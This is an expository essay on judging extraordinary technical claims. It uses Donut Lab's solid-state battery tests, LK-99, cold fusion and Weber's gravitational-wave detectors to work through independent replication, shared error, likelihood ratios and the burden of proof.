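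In late March, Electrek (2026) pointed out that Donut Lab had published five VTT reports and none of them covered energy density or cycle life. VTT had marked the reports confidential and sent copies only to the customer and its own registry, so Donut Lab decided what the public saw and when. Donut Lab deserves some credit for publishing whole reports, including the 90 °C abort and the lost vacuum. Outsiders later used those reports to work out what the cell probably was.

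### Reading a chemistry from a voltage curve

In June, Ryan Hughes, a battery researcher who runs the YouTube channel Ziroth, published an investigation with more than 20 battery experts. According to Electrek's *Donut Lab's 'solid-state' battery exposed as regular li-ion in damning investigation* (2026), all of them concluded from VTT's data that the cell was lithium-ion. The technology's supplier, the German company CT Coatings, had promised a sodium-ion cell.

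A battery cell's voltage depends on what its two electrodes are made of and how full of ions each one is, so each pair of electrode materials has a characteristic voltage curve as the cell charges. The V1 cell was at 3.7 to 3.8 volts when half charged. Cells with a nickel-rich positive electrode and a graphite negative electrode are at about the same voltage at that point, while sodium-ion cells don't go much above 3.5 volts.

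Resistance inside the cell raises the voltage curve during charging and lowers it during discharge. This effect shrinks at low currents, so slow tests are the most informative. Readers can do a rough check with the slowest measurement in Smolander (2026), *Donut Lab Battery V1 swelling test*. Dividing energy by charge gives an average of 3.76 volts while charging and 3.56 while discharging, and the average without this effect lies between them.

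The second clue also came from Smolander's report. A cell swells as it charges because ions enter its negative electrode. If that electrode is graphite, lithium ions rearrange between its layers partway through charging, which puts a kink in the swelling curve at around 50 to 70% charge. Sodium ions do not fit between graphite's layers. Smolander found that the V1 cell swelled by about 4.4% and that its swelling curve had a feature at about 70% charge, both when charging and when discharging.

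Another chemistry could match one voltage reading by coincidence, but it is far less likely to match the whole curve and the swelling too, so this evidence deserves a high likelihood ratio in favor of lithium-ion. Potassium, for example, also enters graphite, but it makes graphite expand several times as much as lithium does, which is hard to reconcile with 4.4% swelling. The 20 experts read the same few graphs, so their agreement does not count as 20 independent measurements, but it does make a simple misreading unlikely.

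The voltage curves don't support headlines that called the battery "not solid-state". The voltage depends on the electrodes and hardly at all on the electrolyte between them, so a lithium-ion cell with a solid electrolyte could give the same curve. The investigators also calculated an energy density of about 298 Wh/kg, typical of a good conventional cell. At that density the cell would weigh about 315 grams, 80 grams more than Donut Lab's claim implied, and weighing it on a kitchen scale would have shown the difference.

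In *Donut Labin kriitikolla kytkös akkuteollisuuden jättiin?*, the Finnish trade journalist Veijo Ojanperä asked whether a critic of Donut Lab had ties to a major battery company. Such a tie would be a reason to check the critic's argument closely, but it could not have changed the data, which came from VTT and which Donut Lab itself had published.

Marko Lehtimäki, Donut Lab's chief executive, told Finnish media that the motorcycles did not contain 400 Wh/kg cells and that the cell VTT had tested "is not even the cell that's going to be shipped to customers". If so, the spring's reports gave buyers no direct evidence about the cells they would receive.

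### 409 watt-hours per kilogram

On 2 September Donut Lab published the measurement that critics had been asking for. Hentunen (2026), in *Donut Battery V1.5 Energy Density Test*, found 409.3 Wh/kg and 804.7 Wh/L in a single cell that Donut Lab had supplied. He described the cell as an "energy-optimised variant" of V1. He weighed it but published the densities without the weight or capacity used to calculate them.

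VTT tested this cell under gentler conditions than V1, discharging it at 0.1C from 4.25 down to 2.3 volts. Its standard test of V1 used 1C from 4.15 down to 2.7 volts. Both changes extract more energy, as Electrek's *Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test* (2026) noted. But they probably don't explain the whole gap. The increase from 298 to 409 Wh/kg is 37%, and in Smolander's tests a fivefold slower discharge gave V1 only 7% more energy. The wider voltage range would have to supply most of the rest, which is unlikely. V1.5 was almost certainly a better cell than V1, unless the June estimate was badly wrong.

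The result therefore makes it very probable that Donut Lab had at least one cell of about 400 Wh/kg. It is weak evidence for a solid electrolyte, because Amprius already sells a 450 Wh/kg lithium-ion cell with a liquid one. The result is also hard to reconcile with a statement by Ville Piippo, the chief technology officer, in Donut Lab's *Independent test confirms energy density of Donut Battery* that V1.5 had the same chemistry as the cells VTT had tested earlier. Commercial cells with a nickel-rich electrode and graphite reach about 250 to 300 Wh/kg, so if Hughes's experts were right about V1, a cell with the same chemistry should not have come close to 409 Wh/kg.

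### The Intertek samples

The same announcement described tests by Intertek, an international testing company, on what Donut Lab called its next-generation cells. Intertek drove a steel nail through a fully charged cell, which stayed stable for an hour. In another cell, it found several layers connected in series, a design called bipolar. Piippo argued that a bipolar cell "is possible only with a solid electrolyte" because a liquid would seep between the layers. CleanTechnica's *Donut Lab Reveals Amazing Performance Tests* (2026) agreed, calling the evidence "incontrovertible".

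Both tests are weaker evidence than that. Toyota has sold hybrid cars with bipolar nickel-metal hydride batteries, which contain a liquid electrolyte, since 2021. Sealing layers against a liquid is difficult, so a bipolar design is some evidence for a solid or a gel, but Intertek had confirmed only the structure, not the electrolyte. In nail tests, small cells with a fully gelled electrolyte have stayed below 25 °C, while similar cells with a liquid one exceeded 400 °C.

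On 22 September Intertek reported that its analysts had dissolved about half a gram of electrode and current-collector material in nitric acid and measured 3.4 parts per million of lithium and 632 of sodium. Lehtimäki said the test showed that the battery was "neither a lithium-ion nor a sodium battery".

For the sample tested, the arithmetic supports him. Each lithium ion carries one unit of charge, so a gram of lithium can carry at most 3.86 ampere-hours. A cell like V1, which held 26 ampere-hours, would need at least 6.7 grams of lithium, or about 2% of a 315-gram cell. At 3.4 parts per million, such a cell would contain about a milligram, enough for 0.004 ampere-hours. The sodium would supply about 0.2 ampere-hours, so neither could run the battery.

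The sample may not represent the battery, because Donut Lab took the cell apart itself and delivered the pieces. It also ordered measurements of only those two elements. Lambert (2026), in *Donut Lab really wants us to believe its 'miracle solid-state battery'*, pointed out that Intertek had not looked for potassium, magnesium, zinc or aluminium, so the analysis didn't reveal what the cell ran on.

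Evertiq's *Donut Labs batteri testat av Intertek* (2026) found nothing in Intertek's report that linked the sample to V1.5. Lehtimäki said in a video that the sample was the same type of cell as in the nail and bipolar tests, and did not mention the energy-density test. According to CleanTechnica, the bipolar cells gave more than 12 volts, while V1.5 had a recommended maximum of 4.25 volts. By the company's own account, the lithium analysis and the 409 Wh/kg figure come from cells of different construction, and nobody outside the company has shown that they share a chemistry. Evertiq asked Donut Lab about the connection and received no reply.

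### The position in December 2026

In August, Donut Lab promised to have its battery in a car within a year, according to the headline of Ojanperä's *Donut Lab lupaa ihmeakkunsa autoon vuoden sisällä*. In October the company reported a test at −30 °C, and Ojanperä called the results strong in *Donut Labin kylmätestissä kovat tulokset*. How much a cold test shows depends on the current and on which cell the tester used, since a cell that warms itself during a fast discharge can do well in a cold room.

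| Claim | Tester and cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute charging | VTT, one V1 cell | 80% in 4.5 to 4.9 minutes, 100% in 7.3 to 8; one run stopped at 90 °C |
| Works at 100 °C | VTT, one V1 cell | Delivered its charge, but the pouch lost its vacuum |
| Works at −30 °C | October 2026 test | Strong, according to Ojanperä |
| 400 Wh/kg | Hughes's experts, from V1 data | About 298, by calculation |
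| 400 Wh/kg | VTT, one V1.5 cell | 409.3 at a slow discharge |
| Solid electrolyte | Intertek, next-generation cells | Bipolar structure, passed the nail test; no direct identification of the electrolyte |
| Neither lithium-ion nor sodium-ion | Hughes's experts, from V1 data | Lithium-ion with graphite |
| Neither lithium-ion nor sodium-ion | Intertek, pieces supplied by Donut Lab | Only traces of either element |
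| 100,000 cycles | Nobody | No published measurement |
| In customers' vehicles by the end of March | No laboratory needed | Missed |

The missed deadline is the strongest evidence about whether the battery is ready. A company with a finished battery might ship it a few weeks late, but in late September Lambert still found no production vehicle running on it. The voltage and swelling data are strong evidence about what V1 was, and the 409 Wh/kg result is strong evidence about whether Donut Lab can obtain a high-energy cell. The fast-charging, self-discharge and nail tests are very weak evidence, because cells made with known technology could pass them.

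None of this shows what Donut Lab's managers believed. Lauri Peltola, former commercial chief of its manufacturing partner Nordic Nano, filed a criminal complaint in April and alleged that VTT had tested an old generation of battery that the partners had abandoned. Donut Lab denies wrongdoing. Electrek reported in June that the company had raised about $25 million from more than 1,300 mostly small investors, and that Finnish financial and criminal authorities were reportedly investigating, which does not establish wrongdoing. InsideEVs' *A YouTuber Debunked Donut Lab's Solid State Claims* suggests that CT Coatings may have misled the company. Leaked emails in which Donut Lab asked CT Coatings for proof of the specifications are consistent with this, but they also imply that Donut Lab didn't have the proof when it asked.

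The heads of finance, battery projects and production left in November, according to Cedar News' *Kohuyhtiössä tapahtuu taas* (2026). Lehtimäki attributed the changes to the closure of the project-management unit. Managers also leave healthy companies, so their departure is weak evidence about a battery. As of December, Donut Lab's production-ready solid-state battery remains unproven, and its January claim that a single cell with every announced property would be on sale by spring is very probably false.

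### A test that would have settled it early

Donut Lab said in January that the battery was ready for production, so it should have had cells to spare. An outside laboratory could have taken twelve at random from a production batch, numbered them, and run every test on those same cells, under an agreement to publish all the results on a fixed date.

The laboratory would first measure energy density by weighing each cell and discharging it at 1C between the voltage limits on the company's data sheet, which would take an afternoon. It would then charge and discharge six of the cells 1,000 times at 5C. At about 25 minutes a cycle, this would take 17 days, compared with nearly five years for the full 100,000 cycles.

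The short run would still be informative. Makers commonly count a cell as worn out when it has lost 20% of its capacity. If a 100,000-cycle cell faded steadily, it would lose 0.2% in 1,000 cycles. According to Electrek, top commercial lithium-ion cells last 1,000 to 5,000 cycles, so at a steady rate they would lose 4% to 20% over the same run. Real cells fade unevenly, so a 1% loss would not refute the claim, but a 10% loss would.

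Finally, the laboratory would open the other six cells itself, measure all the elements in the electrodes and check for liquid solvent. Only this step could reveal a trade secret, and the laboratory could agree to publish just the amounts of lithium, sodium and solvent. A pass on all three parts would have shown that one kind of cell had all the properties Donut Lab claimed for it, though it would not have been a replication by laboratories that make their own samples. Weight alone would have been a good start, and VTT already had a V1 cell in its laboratory in February.

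## What counts as an independent replication?

If a second laboratory follows the inventor's recipe, makes its own wire and also measures zero resistance, its result is better evidence than another test of the inventor's sample. How much better depends on what the two laboratories have in common, because a mistake they share will give both the same wrong answer.

### Ways to be independent

A replication can differ from the original in its people, funding, samples, apparatus, analysis and choice of test. Each difference exposes some errors but not others.

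| What differs | Errors it can expose | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People | Wishful readings, bad habits, fabrication | A fault in the published recipe |
| Funding | Pressure to find or publish a good result | An honest mistake in the method |
| Samples | A freak or doctored specimen | An impurity that the recipe always produces |
| Apparatus | A loose cable, a badly calibrated meter | A weakness in the measuring method itself |
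| Analysis | Programming errors, convenient choices about which data to drop | Faulty data |
| Choice of test | A test that a false claim can easily pass | A contaminated sample |

Few repeats differ in all six ways. VTT's staff and instruments were independent of Donut Lab, but the company supplied the cells and chose the tests. The most important difference is the one that removes the most likely error. If sceptics suspect an impurity in the wire, repeating the test with a purer wire could settle the matter in a way that a better voltmeter could not.

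If the second laboratory makes its own wire, measures it with its own equipment and finds ordinary resistance, nobody can tell whether the wire or the equipment caused the different result. The two laboratories can find out by each measuring both wires. If the inventor's wire shows zero resistance in both places and the copy shows it in neither, the cause is the wire. If both wires show zero resistance in the inventor's laboratory and neither does in the other, the cause is the equipment, and measuring a wire of known resistance will show whose is wrong.

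### Repeating the recipe or testing the claim

Repeating an experiment with the same procedure shows whether it gives the same result. This exposes flukes and careless work, but it also repeats any flaws in the procedure. Testing the claim itself requires a method with different sources of error.

Researchers usually measure a very small resistance by attaching four contacts to the sample. Two drive a current through it, and the other two measure a voltage. Dividing the voltage by the current gives the resistance between the voltage contacts, excluding the resistance of the leads. But if the sample is a mixture of metal and insulator, the current may flow through the metal along a path that bypasses the voltage contacts. The meter then shows no voltage, so the calculated resistance is zero, even though the material may hardly conduct.

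In 2023, the physicist Jorge Hirsch showed in simulations that this could happen. Yuan, Gu and colleagues describe producing it in the laboratory in *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases* (2026). They made samples containing grains of an insulator, GaNb₄Se₈, and a metal, NbSe₂. In one sample, the resistance dropped sharply at 72 kelvin and then fell to about the lowest value their instrument could register, much as it would in a superconductor. When they measured the three gaps between neighbouring contacts separately, they found that one had become almost completely insulating and cut off a voltage contact. Magnetic tests showed no superconductivity.

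Other laboratories can reproduce a false result of this kind. Since 2018 an Indian group has reported superconductivity near room temperature in silver particles embedded in gold. Other groups have reproduced the drop to zero resistance, but nobody has confirmed that the material superconducts. Yuan and colleagues think the contacts could explain this result and five others, all in mixtures of metallic and insulating material. They have not shown this in the other materials, but the explanation is plausible enough that another four-contact measurement would do almost nothing to confirm superconductivity.

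A magnetic test needs no electrical contacts. A superconductor expels magnetic fields from its interior (the Meissner effect), and a current in a superconducting ring keeps flowing without a battery. *Direct Validation of Superconductivity through Contact-Free Detection of Persistent Supercurrents* (2026) describes using a sensitive magnetometer to look for such currents from outside the sample. Magnetic tests can also mislead, and different groups reported almost every kind of magnetic behaviour in their copies of LK-99. But an iron impurity that disturbs a magnetic reading is unlikely to produce a false zero-resistance reading as well, so passing both tests is much stronger evidence of superconductivity than passing the same test twice.

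### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose a false claim passes a test with probability f, and a fraction s of those false passes comes from a cause that both laboratories share. If the first laboratory got a false pass, there is a probability s that the shared cause produced it, in which case the second laboratory will get one too. Otherwise the second laboratory can pass the claim only through an accident of its own, which has probability f. The probability of a second false pass is therefore

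s + (1 − s)f.

The table assumes that a true claim always passes and that a false one passes 1% of the time.

| Share of false passes with a common cause (s) | Chance of a second false pass | Likelihood ratio of the second pass | Likelihood ratio of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 6% | 17 | 1,700 |
| 10% | 11% | 9 | 920 |
| 50% | 51% | 2 | 200 |
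| 100% | 100% | 1 | 100 |

If only one false pass in a hundred has a cause that the laboratories share, a second success has about half the likelihood ratio it would have if they were independent. At one in ten, it has less than a tenth. Adding laboratories hardly helps if they all share the cause. However many succeed, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/(f × s), where f is the false-pass rate and s is the fraction of false passes with a shared cause. When f is 1% and s is 10%, that limit is 1,000, so ten such laboratories provide weaker evidence than two that share no causes.

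The probability f also depends on how many samples each laboratory makes. Yuan and colleagues saw false zero resistance in 3% of their samples. If a laboratory makes 100 such samples and reports only the best, the chance that it finds at least one false superconductor is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Two laboratories that both work this way will usually confirm each other, even if they have had no contact. A second group should therefore report how many samples it made and how many showed zero resistance.

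The best evidence for room-temperature superconductivity under high pressure comes from Song and colleagues, who reported it in thirteen runs. That makes a fluke very unlikely, but one team did all the runs. They found zero resistance and a transition that moved to lower temperatures in a magnetic field, and both findings depend on measuring resistance. Yuan and colleagues note that the samples' resistance above the transition ranged from 0.05 to 200 ohms, which they take as a sign of insulating material in the mixture. Other groups have reported trapped magnetic fields in similar compounds, so the evidence for superconductivity in these compounds doesn't depend only on electrical measurements. For Song's 298-kelvin compound, a magnetic test in another laboratory would add more evidence than a fourteenth run by the same team.

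### What a failed repeat is worth

A failure counts against a claim only as far as the attempt could have succeeded. Let p be the probability that an attempt would succeed if the claim were true, and let f again be the probability that it would seem to succeed if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio of a failure is

(1 − p) / (1 − f).

Suppose a strong attempt would find a real effect 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, with f at 1% for both. If the strong attempt fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.99, which divides the odds by about 10 and lowers a 50% probability to 9%. If the weak attempt fails, the ratio is 0.9/0.99, which lowers a 50% probability only to 48%. It would take about 24 independent weak failures to lower the probability as much as one strong failure.

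Some replication attempts provide no evidence for or against a claim. A team at Charles University in Prague (2023) reported that its first attempt to make LK-99 had produced a different material because it had mixed the powders in the wrong ratio. An attempt is stronger evidence if the team confirmed that it had made the right material and that its instruments could detect the effect in a sample known to have it.

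Failures can share a cause just as successes can. Suppose the inventor's claim is true, but there is a 20% chance that his recipe leaves out an essential step and nobody else can succeed. Otherwise, each laboratory independently has a 60% chance of success. The probability that n laboratories all fail is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4ⁿ, which never drops below 20%. So no number of failures can reduce the odds that the claim is true by more than a factor of five. Reducing them further requires testing the inventor's own wire, watching him make one, or finding out what produced his result.

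### LK-99, July to August 2023

The LK-99 team posted two preprints on 22 July 2023. In one, *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) interpreted a pellet's levitation over a magnet as the Meissner effect. A video showed a coin-shaped sample wobbling with one edge on the magnet.

Scientific American noted that the preprints included a detailed recipe. Common powders are heated at 725 °C for a day to make one ingredient and at 550 °C for two days to make another, and the two are then baked together at 925 °C for 5 to 20 hours. Many university laboratories could do this in a week. Even so, Abramian, Kuzanyan and colleagues (2023) warned in *Some remarks on possible superconductivity of composition Pb9CuP6O25* that other groups would not easily reproduce the original results.

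The first attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. On 31 July an Indian group reported in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023) that the recipe gave the right structure but the material neither levitated nor showed strong diamagnetism, the tendency to repel a magnet. On 1 August a video from China's Huazhong University of Science and Technology appeared to show a tiny flake partly levitating. The same week, a team at China's Southeast University reported that the resistance of one of its samples fell to the noise level of its instrument at 110 kelvin. Neither Chinese result replicated the claim, though social media treated both as confirmations. Ordinary magnetism can make a flake partly levitate, and 110 kelvin was 290 degrees below the temperature the Koreans had announced. The Southeast team found no Meissner effect and, according to Yuan and colleagues,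 later ruled out superconductivity.

People offered ordinary explanations within days. Derrick VanGennep, a former Harvard physicist working in finance, noticed that the pellet in the Korean video seemed to balance on one edge, whereas a levitating superconductor can spin freely or hang upside down. Garisto reports that VanGennep pressed graphite shavings into a pellet, glued iron filings to it and filmed it doing what LK-99 did. On 7 August a Peking University team found the same half-levitation in its own samples and traced it to ferromagnetism, the kind of magnetism found in iron.

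On 8 August the Chinese Academy of Sciences team published a comparison of LK-99 samples containing small and large amounts of copper sulfide. In a narrow sense this was a successful replication, since the impure sample reproduced the drop in resistance at about 112 °C that had convinced the Korean team. The recipe makes such impurities hard to avoid, because it leaves 17 parts of copper and 5 of sulfur for each part of LK-99.

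On 14 August, 23 days after the preprints, the Max Planck team in Stuttgart reported pure crystals of LK-99, grown by a method that kept sulfur out. The crystals were purple and transparent, with a resistance of millions of ohms. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) describes washing the copper sulfide out of ordinary LK-99, which left a semiconductor.

The answer came quickly because the recipe was public and cheap, and the claimed effect needed no special pressure or cooling. Dozens of groups could try it and check the structure of what they had made. Their failures alone would have left room for doubt, because everyone might have missed the same trick. The explanations of the resistance drop and the half-levitation were more damaging because they showed that both signals were about as likely in an ordinary mixture as in a superconductor.

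Nobody outside the team had tested the original LK-99 samples. Monash Lens' *Hopes fade for ‘room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99, but quantum zero-resistance research continues* rightly pointed out that nobody had proved these samples did not superconduct, although the evidence favoured other explanations. A Korean verification committee asked for a sample on 3 August, and the team said it would provide one after a journal finished reviewing its paper.

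In August 2023 Sukbae Lee, one of the originators of LK-99, said that other scientists would replicate the result in about a month, according to the journalist Kim (2023) in *Korea's new superconductor will be verified*. His former colleague Young-Wan Kwon later told a lecture audience that only Lee could make LK-99, if the translation in Inquirer Technology's *LK-99 paper will allegedly prove its validity* is right.

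Work on related materials continued. *Possible Meissner effect near room temperature in copper-substituted lead apatite* (2024), from a group of Chinese and Japanese institutions, describes a sample that repelled a weak magnetic field but was attracted to a field eight times stronger. In March 2024 Hyun-Tak Kim, another member of the LK-99 team, presented a successor material called PCPOSOS to the American Physical Society. Asia Business Daily reports that he claimed zero resistance, a Meissner effect and partial levitation. The Korea Daily's *Real or not?* pointed out that a superconductor should levitate fully.

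Kim has since turned to theory, and his new journal article attributes superconductivity in general to shear stress in the crystal (박, 2026, *전기저항 제로 초전도 원인은 '응력'…"115년 난제 풀릴까*). According to an August 2025 headline on the same Korean news site, he had confirmed "nanovolt-level resistance" in connection with LK-99. A tiny voltage would not be enough to show superconductivity, because the false superconductors made by Yuan and colleagues gave readings of about ten nanovolts, and LK-99 is also a mixture of conducting and insulating materials.

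### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons said at a University of Utah press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. One electrode was made of palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. They said the cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, in some runs over 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium. They also reported neutrons, which deuterium nuclei emit when they fuse.

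The heat Fleischmann and Pons reported did not match their neutron counts. Two fusing deuterium nuclei release about 3.7 million electronvolts on average, and about half of the reactions emit a neutron, so one watt of fusion would produce about 850 billion neutrons a second. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 a second and suggested that an unknown nuclear process made most of the heat. This would explain why there were so few neutrons, but it lowered the claim's prior probability, because the claim now required new nuclear physics as well as a new way to start the reaction.

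Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, some working from newspaper photographs because the announcement had come before the paper. On 10 April a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons. Three days later it withdrew the announcement because it had found that heat set off its detector. Caltech and MIT found nothing convincing, and neither did the British laboratory at Harwell, which Fleischmann had advised. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive.

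Some researchers kept reporting excess heat. Michael McKubre and colleagues at SRI International, a Californian research institute, ran many experiments in the 1990s. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, they saw excess heat only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold. If so, failed attempts below the threshold are little evidence about what happens above it. But excess heat is hard to measure reliably. The cell constantly takes in electrical power, so a small error in the heat balance can look like a new source of energy, and laboratories that use the same kind of heat measurement can share the error.

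Google later paid about $10 million for a programme to re-examine cold fusion, with teams at several universities and a national laboratory. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reported no evidence of the effect. The attempt was strong because the researchers had good equipment and years to work. They also had reason to welcome a positive result, since they suspected that other scientists had dismissed the subject too early. However, they found it hard to keep highly loaded palladium stable for long enough to measure, which weakened the test. They wrote that "continued skepticism of cold fusion is justified" but that nobody could yet rule it out entirely.

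In August 2025 Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) published a positive result in *Nature*, using a bench-top machine described in UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025). The machine fires deuterium ions at a palladium target, where some fuse with deuterium already inside. An electrochemical cell attached to the target forces in more deuterium. UBC says one volt achieved what would otherwise take 800 atmospheres of pressure. With the cell on, the fusion rate rose by 15% on average, with an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points according to the preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*.

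EEPower notes that the group counted neutrons instead of relying on excess heat, which lets an experiment detect a much smaller effect. Nature Asia puts the machine's output at about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input. No calorimeter could detect so little heat against that input, but by the arithmetic above, that output corresponds to roughly 850 neutrons a second, which a detector can count.

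The writer Philip Ball says the result vindicates Berlinguette's team, and it does vindicate their view that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying. It doesn't support Fleischmann and Pons's claim that fusion started by itself in the electrode and gave out useful heat. In the UBC machine, fast ions start the fusion, and electrochemistry only adds fuel for them to hit. The machine consumes about 15 billion times more energy than it releases, and according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025), it is unlikely to become an energy source.

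Another lab still needs to repeat the 15% increase. The increase is over seven standard errors from zero, but OPERA's finding that neutrinos arrived early was six standard errors from zero and proved wrong. UBC reports that Berlinguette has invited other scientists to use the set-up as a "reference experiment", which the field lacked in 1989. Berkeley Lab (2026) advertises a related method that triggers fusion in loaded metals with alpha particles instead of an ion beam. Using a different trigger is a useful step towards independence, but the listing offers the technology for licensing, and a Berkeley physicist, Thomas Schenkel, co-authored both *Nature* papers. A neutron count by a group with no such ties would be better evidence.

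### The experimenter's regress

When a replication attempt fails, the claimant can always say the critics did it badly. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in the 1980s that this reply can be hard to answer in principle. A good experiment is one that gets the right result, but when nobody knows whether the effect exists, they can only learn the right result by doing a good experiment. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

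His main case was the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium cylinders in his laboratory were ringing as waves passed through them. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber thought their detectors were worse than his, and they thought his analysis was wrong. There was no known wave they could use to test whose equipment worked.

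The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can calibrate a detector on something they understand. Here they gave the cylinders small electrical pushes of known strength and checked whether the equipment registered them. The critics' method of analysis detected these pushes much better than Weber's did. Weber answered that his method might be better for real waves, which could have a different shape. The critics then ran his method on their own data and still found nothing. They also found an error in his computer program and showed that one of his reported matches between two distant detectors came from comparing recordings made four hours apart.

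Collins was right that calibration assumes the artificial signal resembles the unknown one, but that assumption can usually be tested, so the circularity seldom lasts long. Far more sensitive instruments detected gravitational waves in 2015, but the waves were much too weak for Weber's cylinders to have registered them at the rate he claimed.

For a claimed superconductor, an outsider can ask whether the laboratory's equipment gives the right answer on a known superconductor and on a mixture of metal and insulator. For cold fusion, an electric heater of known power can calibrate the heat measurement, and a radioactive source can calibrate the neutron counter. The material also needs a check that doesn't depend on the claimed effect. The Indian group, for example, used X-rays to show that it had made LK-99. Yuan and colleagues cite researchers who made the intended high-pressure hydrides in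 about a quarter of some 300 attempts and saw superconductivity in every success. That is impressive if X-rays identified the successes, but it means little if the team counted attempts as successes because they superconducted.

SRI's loading threshold makes the complaint that critics used the wrong material defensible, because researchers can measure how much hydrogen the palladium holds without looking at the heat. The claim then predicts heat above the threshold and none below it. The defence fails if experimenters decide that a cell was well loaded only after it produces heat, or raise the threshold each time a well-loaded cell produces none.

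Appeals to skill can also be honest. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, and found that nobody succeeded from published papers alone. Those who succeeded had spent time with people who had already built one. There was no regress, because anyone could see whether a finished laser worked, since its beam could burn concrete. The skill spread from person to person until many laboratories had it.

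The claim that an effect exists but only one person can produce it is less probable than the claim that the effect exists. By the rule of succession, the inventor's wire had a prior of 1 in 22. Suppose that one in ten real discoveries of this sort would need a skill that no competent stranger could learn from the recipe. If many strong attempts then fail, they rule out the other nine, and the probability that his claim is true falls to about 1 in 210. He can still explain the failures by saying that only he has the skill, but his claim is now roughly ten times less likely than it was before the attempts.

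If the inventor has the skill, he can show it without publishing anything more. He can make a wire in a critic's laboratory, with the critic's powders and furnace, and let the critic measure it. Or he can teach a visitor, who returns to their own laboratory and makes another.

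## Who has to prove what, and how high should the bar be?

An inventor may refuse to make his wire in a critic's laboratory and challenge his critics to prove that it doesn't work. They will probably reply that the burden of proof is on him. That phrase can mean either the duty to supply evidence or the amount of evidence required. His critics can agree that he must supply the evidence and still disagree about whether one resistance curve is enough.

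The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore explained the burden of proof with an example that *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) analyses. A wants M to invest in his property, and B wants M to keep the money. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable, so A has to give him reasons. B doesn't have to show that the investment would lose money, because M keeps his money if he stays in doubt. Wigmore called A's burden "the risk of nonpersuasion". It usually falls on whoever wants other people to change what they believe or do, such as an inventor asking for money.

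Lawyers distinguish this burden of persuasion, which stays with one side throughout a trial, from the burden of production, which is the duty to bring evidence on a particular point and can pass back and forth. If the inventor publishes a resistance curve, his critics have to explain it. If they show that badly placed contacts would give the same curve, he has to answer them. But if M is still in doubt at the end, the inventor has failed to prove it.

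The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have called the use of such legal ideas in everyday argument a "hasty transference". They have a point about belief, because a court must reach a verdict, while a reader can give the wire a 7% chance without reaching one. But an investor with a deadline has to decide, much as a court does.

### "Nobody has proved me wrong"

In 1952 the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined a man who claims that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but Russell thought it would be absurd for the man to expect belief for that reason. Under Bayes' rule, failing to see the teapot has a likelihood ratio of 1, because nobody would see it whether or not it existed. Its probability stays where it started, which was close to zero because nobody in 1952 could have put a teapot there.

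Philosophers since John Locke have called this the argument from ignorance. Textbooks list it as a fallacy, but people often use similar arguments sensibly, for example when they say a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. The strength of such an argument depends on how likely somebody was to find the missing evidence if it existed.

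Suppose a drug is equally likely to be toxic or safe, and a test flags 70% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of safe ones. A drug that the test flags is 93% likely to be toxic, and a drug that it clears is 76% likely to be safe. Clearing a drug is therefore evidence that it is safe, though weaker than the evidence of toxicity from flagging one. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) showed that, starting from even odds, this holds for any informative test that is better at clearing safe drugs than at catching toxic ones.

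They also give the example of a staff picnic. The organiser says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied yet, this is no evidence either way, but if everybody has replied, Smith is coming. Suppose a share r of the staff have replied, and people who are coming reply as often as people who aren't. The likelihood ratio in favour of Smith coming, given that he hasn't declined, is then 1/(1 − r). If 80% have replied, the ratio is 5, which raises a 50% chance that he is coming to 83%.

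The same formula applies to a claim that nobody has refuted. Here r is the share of similar false claims that somebody would have refuted by now, assuming that true claims are never refuted. If r is 5%, as it might be for an obscure patent, the lack of a refutation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.05. If r is 95%, as it might be for a claim as famous and easy to test as LK-99, two years without a refutation would multiply those odds by 20. An inventor who cites the lack of a refutation should therefore be able to name people who tried to refute the claim.

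Hahn and Oaksford's team tested whether people reason this way. They asked 72 students to rate arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. On all four topics, the students found arguments based on information missing from a source less convincing than arguments based on information in it. But the ratings depended on how complete the students could expect the source to be. They were fairly convinced that a book was on the shelf if the catalogue did not list it as missing (6.2 out of 10), although this argument has the same form as "ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't". The ratings measure what people find persuasive, which may differ from what is justified, but here the two largely agree.

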